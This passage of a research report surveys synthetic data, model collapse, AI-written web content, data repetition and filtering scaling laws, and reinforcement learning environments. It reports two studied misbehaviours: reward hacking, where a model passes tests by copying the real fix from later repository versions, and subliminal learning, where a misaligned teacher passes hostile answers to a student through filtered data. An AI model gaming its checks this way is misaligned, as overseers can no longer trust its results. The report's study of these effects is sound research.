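Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

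In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original text, and their perplexity on real text got worse. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly.

Later generations of the model produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, so their output became less varied. They also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never produce. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Discouraging repetition did not help, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original.

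Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably sped up the loss of rare content. They also fine-tuned one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a large model trained from scratch would decline.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet doesn't delete the old text. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories. When they replaced the previous dataset with each generation's output, the loss on real stories rose from one generation to the next. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell.

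Accumulating data also gave the models more training text. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers replaced the data but made each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Sampling that favoured probable words also made the loss rise faster when data was replaced, which supports the concern about beam search.

They explained the result with linear regression, where a model estimates a list of coefficients w from noisy examples. Each round uses the same inputs, and the current model supplies new labels with fresh noise. If e_i is the error that the noise in round i would cause by itself, replacing the data gives

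w_i = w_(i−1) + e_i.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and after n rounds the squared error is n times that of the first model. With accumulated data, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset. The older batches still imply w_(i−1), and the new one implies w_(i−1) + e_i, so averaging over all i batches gives

w_i = w_(i−1) + e_i/i.

The squared error is now proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column gives approximate values for synthetic datasets that grow but include no original data.

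| Round | Replaced data | Growing synthetic data only | Accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to inputs that change between rounds. It finds that the error grows without limit with probability one when new data replaces old data, but that the expected error stays bounded when data accumulates.

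In this setting, the error stays bounded, but the synthetic examples don't reduce it. After 100 rounds, the accumulated dataset is 100 times as large as the first, yet the squared error is 63% higher. The same number of real examples would have cut it to about a hundredth of its original value.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps improving as the dataset grows. For linear regression with d coefficients and n examples, they found that the error is approximately

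σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels differ systematically from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Unless the synthetic share falls towards zero, the error eventually stops improving.

"Strong Model Collapse" reports that even 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. That is true in the limit of infinite data, but the error floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. For example, with σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 0.1, making half the data synthetic gives a floor of 0.025, which equals the ordinary error at 4,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.00001, and the ordinary error doesn't fall to that level until there are 10 million examples.

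Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model on simple stories, had it write new ones, and then trained models on mixtures of the two. Loss fell more slowly when a larger share of the stories was synthetic. The researchers expected loss to eventually plateau, but the runs did not establish that it would.

This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because the two teams define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while this result concerns whether more data keeps reducing it. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and researchers disagreed about whether the model had collapsed.

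The regression theory also assumes that real data comes from the same distribution as the test data. Raw web pages don't meet that condition for a model meant to answer questions or solve problems. Rewriting the pages can bring them closer to the test distribution, which is why synthetic text can improve benchmark scores even though the formula suggests it would be harmful.

### Selecting what models write

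A verifier, a program or model that checks answers, can reduce the errors in synthetic data. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 93%.

The verifier adds information that the generator's output didn't contain. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, this reduces c², so a developer can use a larger share of synthetic data before reaching the same floor. They wrote in 2024 that there was still little rigorous research on how well such selection works. Julia Kempe, one of the team, also co-wrote the 2025 conference paper *Beyond Model Collapse: Scaling Up with Synthesized Data Requires Verification*.

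Selecting from a model's output can't restore what the model never produces, and a verifier that accepts only familiar kinds of answers could reduce variety further. Checking an arithmetic answer is also much easier than checking an essay. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) selects synthetic training images for variety, using entropy, a measure of spread. This improved the quality of generated images and the model's ability to produce new ones instead of copying its training data.

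### Which setting resembles practice?

What developers do is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. They keep old web crawls, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories have large stores of text from before chatbots. Developers also filter new pages and deliberately mix synthetic text with human writing.

But a developer with a limited compute budget can't train on everything collected so far. The most realistic of the simple settings is therefore one where data accumulates and each model trains on a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the loss appears to stabilize in such experiments, though nobody had yet proved that it must.

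Several theoretical papers suggest that keeping a reliable source of data matters more than avoiding synthetic text altogether. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that repeated training stays within a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data ultimately comes from stable sources.

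Catastrophic collapse of frontier models therefore seems unlikely. A gradual loss of rare knowledge and unusual language is more plausible, and it could go unnoticed because average loss and common benchmarks barely measure it. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some rare content to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated how much AI writing Common Crawl contains. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They ran one AI detector on every page and a second on the English ones. To correct for detector errors, they used texts of known origin and crawls from before 2022, when almost no pages should have contained AI writing.

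By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
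| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Nearly four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the two least central groups of sites, which include many small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. A developer could therefore avoid some AI text by favouring well-connected sites, but would also lose much of the web's variety.

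Graphite's estimate that AI generates more than half of new online content is higher than a crawl-based estimate partly because it covers newly published articles, while a crawl also includes old pages. AI use also varies by type of publication. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of them.

The 24% figure is a share of pages, not tokens, and includes human writing edited with AI. It also describes the crawl before quality filtering, which could raise or lower the share. A classifier such as DCLM's, which was trained partly on model-written answers, might favour AI text.

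Visokay and colleagues did not test whether newer crawls train worse models, and the spread of AI text doesn't by itself show that they do. A direct test would be to train models with the same recipe on equal amounts of text from old and new crawls, filtered the same way. Even then, the crawls would differ in subject matter and in which sites allowed crawling. Removing detected AI text from half of the new sample would help separate the effect of AI text from these differences.

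### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model trained on accurate, varied text can still pick up unwanted traits from the model that wrote it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. They first reported it in 2025 and studied it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

Researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls did not show this change.

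Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. This training also made it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on numbers this teacher generated gave such answers almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students of the control teachers did so less than 1% of the time. In a more realistic test, the same teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and anything another model judged suspicious, but the student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time.

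The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. Numbers from one model did not reliably influence a student built on a different one, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. This suggests the numbers did not contain a coded message about owls, since other models should have been able to learn it too. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect.

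Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step u. Let J be the table of how fast the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Ju. A student that takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference moves by ηJᵀJu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two steps is

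u · ηJᵀJu = η|Ju|².

This can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, and it usually moves partly in the same direction. If that step made the teacher favour owls, training the student to copy its numbers pushes the student towards owls too. The argument fails if the two start from different models, because the same parameter can have a different function in each. The theorem covers only one very small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary training.

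Later research has questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It cites successful demonstrations on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues' results with open models were less consistent, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all.

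The risk is probably small when a company pretrains a model from random parameters on web pages that an unrelated model rewrote. It is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. Filtering that text for harmful content may not be enough, so the company also needs to know which model wrote it and how that model behaves.

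## What can more compute buy when fresh data runs short?

A developer with a fixed corpus can still make a training run longer by training many times on only the best pages, keeping more pages and training on each once, or having a model rewrite the text. All three use extra compute to train on more tokens, but those tokens may improve the model much less than fresh ones would.

### Repeating the same text

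Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on subsets of C4, for anything from one epoch to 1,500. They fitted a scaling law in which a token counts for less each time the model sees it again. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model sees it R more times after the first pass, the effective number of tokens is

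D_eff = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

The fitted value of R\* is about 15, so repetition can never make a corpus worth more than 16 times its size.

| Passes through the corpus | Equivalent passes' worth of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Repeating training data a few times does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Models with 4.2 billion parameters also scored about as well on 19 language tasks after four epochs as after one.

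The formula predicts better results than very long runs achieve. In runs of 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through because the models were overfitting, or memorizing their training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Repeating only a small part of a corpus can also harm a model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing a model 0.1% of its data 100 times made it significantly worse.

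They also found that a developer short of text should increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the size of the model. With 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 27% fewer parameters reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla rule. Developers could also stretch the corpus by adding computer code, since Python could make up half of the training tokens without lowering the average score on the language tasks.

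### Why the best filter depends on the compute budget

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of raw web text and a filter that keeps the best 10 billion. To train on 100 billion tokens, it can use the raw text once or the filtered text ten times. By the formula above, the ten passes are worth 78 billion fresh tokens of the same quality. Filtering is therefore worthwhile if a filtered token is worth at least 1.3 raw ones.

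For a run of a trillion tokens, the developer would have to repeat the filtered text 100 times, and those passes would be worth only 160 billion fresh tokens. Ten passes through the raw text would be worth 777 billion. With the same text and filter, a filtered token would now have to be worth 4.9 raw ones for the filtered text to match the raw text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues observed this reversal in models that learn to match pictures with captions (*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, 2024). They started with 128 million pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that keeps about a tenth of them. When the models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million examples, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better, because models trained on the filtered pairs had by then seen each one more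 than 30 times.

To predict the best cutoff, they divided the data into tenths by quality and measured how quickly each tenth lost its value with repetition. In their law, the error falls as a power of the number of examples, and each repeat brings the exponent closer to zero. The best tenth was at first much more useful than the fourth-best, but after four passes it was less useful than the fourth-best was on its first. Under this law, the best choice was to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

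These cutoffs don't apply to language models. A model that matches pictures to captions compares each picture with many captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool.

Filtering gave mixed results in the text experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They kept the quarter of their pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best and repeated them almost twice, which improved scores on the language tasks. Removing every page with overlapping text left so little that they had to repeat it four times, and scores did not improve. They recommend using strict filters only on noisy corpora.

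### A fixed corpus with unlimited compute

Compute may eventually become so plentiful that developers care only about getting the most out of their text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this case with 200 million tokens of filtered web text. They first tuned the usual training recipe, adding epochs and parameters until neither helped. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

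The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorization. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual value. With this change, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

Training several models (an ensemble) and averaging their predictions helped even more. The models differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the data. One theory is that each model learns some useful patterns in the text and misses others, so the average uses more of them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

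The table gives the gain in data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Measured, with 1.4-billion-parameter models | Extrapolated to unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.75 (five models) | 5.17 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The measured gain of 3.75 is more reliable, but it required an ensemble of five models. If each model trained for 16 epochs, as the paper's tuning rule suggests, the ensemble used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the compute needed to train one model of the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for a single pass over the same text.

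Running an ensemble also takes more compute than running one model, but distillation removes most of the difference. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size produced a better model. The studies of rewriting lacked this kind of result, but here both models were tiny and the gain came from using a small corpus more fully.

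In a separate experiment, they further trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the full run used the original settings. On 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated epochs alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 35.8%, so similar tuning might have improved the full run too.

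The gains in pretraining were about the same at every corpus size tested, but the largest corpus had 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's training set was 20,000 times as large. The gains also come from better training on an unchanged corpus, so they count as progress in algorithms rather than data.

### A law for repeated and rewritten tokens

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put repetition and rewriting into one scaling law. They call text seen for the first time fresh, and repeats or rewrites of it derived. With D fresh tokens and D′ derived ones, their compute-data law is

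L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β,

where η is the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one. If η is 1, a repeat is as good as new text, and if η is 0, it is useless. The value of η falls as derived tokens pile up:

η = (R\*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R\*)), with r = D′/D.

As in the earlier law, the derived tokens can never add more than R\* times the fresh corpus. But here R\* depends on the size of the model and the number of fresh tokens per parameter:

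ln R\* = ln K + ρ ln(D/N) + σ ln N.

The law was fitted to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on text from Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. For the rewriting runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrased each document up to 16 times in formats such as questions, mathematical problems and tables.

| Strategy | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 10.93 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
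| Paraphrasing | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 |

All the exponents are negative, so derived tokens help less as the model or the supply of fresh text grows. The decline is much steeper for paraphrasing.

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter. The logarithms of 20 and 600 million are 3.00 and 20.21. For repetition, ln R\* = 10.93 − 0.42 × 3.00 − 0.41 × 20.21 = 1.38, so R\* is about 4.0. The same calculation for paraphrasing gives 0.7. The effective size of the corpus, in billions of tokens, is then:

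| Derived tokens (billions) | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 22.6 | 18.5 |
| 36 | 37.3 | 20.5 |
| 108 | 54.9 | 20.6 |
| No limit | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Paraphrasing has almost reached its limit after three versions of each document, while repetition is still useful after ten epochs.

Under the fitted constants, this model's predicted loss before any repetition is 2.71, of which 0.67 comes from its limited size and 0.68 from its limited data. Unlimited repetition would remove about half of the loss from limited data, or 0.34, and unlimited paraphrasing only 0.14. The developer would then need fresh text or a larger model to reduce the loss further.

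At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. This comparison leaves out the compute used to write the paraphrases. A 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.4 billion operations to write a token, while training a 50-million-parameter model on that token takes only 0.3 billion. Relative to training compute, paraphrasing therefore adds the most compute for the smallest models, which are also where it looks best.

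### Does rewriting stop helping large models?

Qin and colleagues extended their law to larger models and concluded that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters. For a model of that size with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants give an R\* of 0.03, so even unlimited paraphrases would help only as much as 3% more text. They also concluded that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should be trained with fewer repetitions of the data.

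The law isn't precise enough to establish this. When it was fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 600 million, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. For the 600-million-parameter model in the example, that is about 0.2, more than the entire benefit of paraphrasing.

The four-epoch experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues independently tests the compute-data law at larger scale. The law predicts that training an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 44 billion tokens four times, instead of on 178 billion once, would raise the loss by about 2%, but the measured increase was 0.5%. The two teams used different corpora, so the numbers needn't match exactly. Still, the law seems to underestimate the value of repetition for large models, and it could be wrong about paraphrasing too.

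The formula also gives strange results for paraphrasing at the other end of the scale. For a 30-million-parameter model, it puts the maximum effective corpus at about 22 billion tokens with 600 million fresh tokens, but at only 16 billion with 1.2 billion fresh tokens. More fresh text can't lower the true maximum, since a developer could ignore the extra text. The problem arises only with far more paraphrases per document than the 16 tested, but it shows that the formula can't be trusted far outside the tested range.

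Results from larger models also suggest the opposite of what the law predicts for them. The rewrites by Nguyen and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter student trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the case in question, and *BeyondWeb* reports a larger gain at 8 billion parameters. In Moonshot's test on Kimi K2, the most direct comparison of the two strategies, the model learned more facts from ten different rewrites than from ten readings of the original.

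These studies measured something else, so they don't quite refute the law. Most of the rewrites that Nguyen and colleagues used came from pages outside the filtered corpus, and their 70-billion-parameter generator added knowledge from its own training. Qin and colleagues paraphrased only documents that the student also trained on, and their generator had just 1.7 billion parameters. A generator of that size stores far more knowledge than a 30-million-parameter student but not much more than a student its own size, which might explain why its paraphrases helped large students less.

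Their law limits η to at most 1, so it can't represent a rewrite that is better than the web text it replaces. The rewriting studies found such rewrites when they measured benchmarks, where question-and-answer text has an advantage. The difference between loss and benchmarks may not fully explain this conflict, because in the runs behind the law, models with the same loss got about the same benchmark scores whether they had trained on repeats or paraphrases.

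The results are good evidence that a small generator's paraphrases soon stop adding information to a corpus the student already has, but weak evidence about rewriting in general at 7 billion parameters. To settle that broader question, researchers would need to run experiments at that size with several generators and count the compute used to generate the rewrites.

### Adding quality to the scaling law

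Laws for repeated text still treat every fresh token as equally good. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q between 0 and 1:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

To measure the exponent γ, the researchers damaged known fractions of their data. For language modelling, they replaced half of the tokens in up to half of the documents with random ones. If a quarter of the documents were damaged, Q was 0.75. For English-to-German translation, they blanked out half of the tokens instead. They trained one small model design for each task on three amounts of data and seven levels of quality.

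The fitted value of γ was about 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues interpret values below 1 as a sign that models are robust to moderate damage. But γ describes the effect on the loss. To find the effect on the amount of useful data, it has to be divided by β:

D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β).

For language modelling, β was also about 0.40, so the exponent was close to 1. A corpus with half of its documents damaged was worth about as much as a clean corpus half its size. The damaged documents added almost nothing, but the only harm they did was to waste compute. In translation, the exponent was about 0.7 and a half-damaged corpus was worth 62% of a clean one, so the damaged examples were still somewhat useful.

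Web pages can be bad in many different ways, so a single number summarizes their flaws less well than it summarizes random damage. An advertisement, a page of garbled characters and a confidently stated falsehood would each affect a model differently. The experiments also used only one model size for each task, so they don't test whether poor text harms larger models less.

### Can large models absorb poor text?

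*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests this most directly. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping, then measured the loss on three cleaner corpora.

Small models always did better with most of the filters than with no filtering. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually overtook all the others. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss of all.

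The researchers then deliberately added junk to the training data. Strings of random letters did little damage to the larger models. Pages with their words in random order even helped a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, presumably because the model could still learn which words tend to occur together. In a simple linear model they analysed, unrelated tasks interfere with one another only when the model is too small to represent them all. A large language model might similarly keep what it learns from junk separate from everything else it learns.

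This experiment gave the models unlimited compute and very little text. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, so a long run repeated them hundreds of times. With larger samples, models needed more training on the unfiltered text before they outperformed models trained on filtered text. When the sample had 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to outperform one trained on the output of RefinedWeb, the second-strictest of the five filters. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion.

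Extending this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data would beat data filtered with RefinedWeb's method at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. One of their two methods assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at that budget means about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes through the crawl. The other assumes four passes, which means about 170 trillion parameters. They did not make an estimate for stricter filters like DCLM's, and they expect filtering to remain important when compute is limited.

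More practical evidence comes from runs that never repeat text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmarks and compared training on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The top 3% gave the best accuracy when compute was low, but looser cutoffs overtook it as compute grew. Repetition can't explain this, so larger models seem to get more out of varied text. When training got longer but the model stayed the same size, the best cutoff loosened much more slowly. Nemotron-CC is already filtered, however, so keeping all of it is very different from training on a raw crawl.

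Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers and didn't find it. They varied the cutoff, model size and training length, and saw no clear trend in the best cutoff after allowing for random variation. They suggest that the other result depends on extrapolation. The difference may also come from the filters, since one ranked documents by closeness to the benchmarks and the other by closeness to a set of examples. But looser cutoffs did work better at larger scale in Reflection's tests of its own web filter.

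On balance, the evidence favours filtering less strictly for larger models, but not abandoning filters. Training on a poor page takes as much compute as training on a good one, even if the model can tolerate the poor page. That compute is wasted as long as the developer has good pages that the model hasn't been trained on, or has been trained on only a few times. The case for including poor pages becomes strong only when the good text is nearly used up.

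A model that tolerates noise may still be misled by false statements. It can learn to recognize scrambled words, but a page that gives the wrong capital of France looks like any other. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and used a model to compare them with the correct answers. In the four subjects it reports, pages that supported the correct answer were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. This is reassuring for textbook facts, but less so for subjects where errors are widespread. Stricter quality filters may not help with those subjects, because they respond largely to style and topic, so a well-written false statement can pass.

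## Do expert-written tasks and reinforcement learning count as data?

The web is full of finished contracts and spreadsheets but has few records of how people produced them. Developers pay experts to create such records, mostly for post-training. They also train models by scoring their attempts at tasks, a method called reinforcement learning. Whether the resulting gains come from data or from algorithms is disputed.

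### Worked solutions, recordings and rubrics

The simplest made-to-order data is a worked solution, in which an expert writes out the answer to a problem, often with the reasoning behind it. The model learns to predict that text token by token, as in pretraining. Models learn from recorded computer sessions in the same way, but predict the next click or keystroke from what is on the screen.

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, cites job listings in which Surge AI and a competitor, Mercor, seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft market research. Patel thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

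Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For example, a rubric for a memo on a company merger might give three points for noticing that a supplier can cancel its contract after the sale, two for estimating the cost and one for clear writing. A second model grades each memo against the rubric. A developer can use one rubric to grade any number of attempts, whereas a worked solution is a single example.

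### Inside an environment

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, give examples including a code repository and a copy of Excel. The table shows the parts of each, using the simplest possible reward.

| Part | Code repository | Copy of a spreadsheet program |
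|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug | Make a table of revenue by region |
| Tools | Reading and editing files, running commands | Clicking and typing |
| Starting state | The project as it stood before the fix, with a failing test | A file of raw sales data |
| Verifier | Runs the project's tests | Compares the table with a reference solution |
| Reward | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 1 if the tables match, otherwise 0 |

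Small mistakes in these parts can ruin the training. For example, if the repository still contains later versions of the project, the model can copy the real fix from them. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named protection against it as the most important sign of quality. Tests also miss things that matter to a programmer, since badly designed code can pass all of them.

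Copying a commercial website takes a lot of routine programming, and SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reports that laboratories have outsourced much of it. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of the copies are too buggy to be useful.

### Reinforcement learning as a search for good examples

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation. The developer uses compute to generate attempts until a verifier has identified some good ones, then trains the model to predict them, much as the model learned to predict web text.

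The method closest to this description is rejection sampling. The model attempts a task many times, the verifier checks each attempt, and the developer discards the failures and trains the model on the rest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts give np correct solutions on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 100 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 1%, and the developer needs an average of 10,000 attempts for each correct solution instead of 50. This is why Patel thinks reinforcement learning also requires huge numbers of expert demonstrations, which teach the model enough to succeed occasionally.

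As with other synthetic data checked by a verifier, the new information comes from the verifier. Barber and Denain report that some laboratories add successful attempts from reinforcement learning environments to their ordinary training data. One founder told them that laboratories behind the frontier are especially keen to do this because running reinforcement learning at large scale is difficult.

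### What the algorithm contributes

Most reinforcement learning does more than collect correct answers. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i with reward r_i gets the score

a_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The model therefore also learns from failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

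The learning rule is therefore an algorithm that affects how much a model learns from the same tasks. Exploration, meaning how varied the model's attempts are, is another algorithmic factor. The 87% figure assumes independent attempts, but a model that tries the same wrong approach 100 times has a much lower chance of success. Credit assignment, or working out which steps earned the reward, is also difficult. An attempt may be 100,000 tokens long and receive a single reward, and basic GRPO gives every token the same score, including tokens spent on steps that didn't help.

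*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) shows how much a better algorithm can add when the tasks stay the same. A model was trained in ALFWorld, a simulated household, on four types of task, such as heating or cleaning an object. On two types left out of training, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 58.1% and 36.0% of the time. Success rates were about 23 and 14 percentage points higher with a method that trains the model over several successive attempts at a task, so that it benefits from exploring early.

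The data in reinforcement learning also depends on the model, whereas a web page is the same for every model. Two models in the same environment produce different attempts, and a task that suits one may be far too hard for the other. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. An environment can therefore lose its value during a single training run.

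The most workable answer is to divide the credit between data and the training recipe. Tasks, starting states and verifiers are data, because a developer can change them while holding the recipe and compute fixed. The learning rule and the method of exploration belong to the recipe. The model's attempts result from all of these. Millidge attributes most progress to data, but he lists the switch to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main algorithmic improvement of recent years. He adds that it depends heavily on the datasets.

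### How few examples are enough?

Some experiments suggest that a small amount of well-chosen post-training data is enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. They picked the problems from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The model solved 50% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 53% after training on the whole pool and 37% after training on a random 1,000. The contest has only 30 problems, so the model solved four more after training on the selected problems than on the random ones. *LIMO* (2025) reports a similar success with 817 examples.

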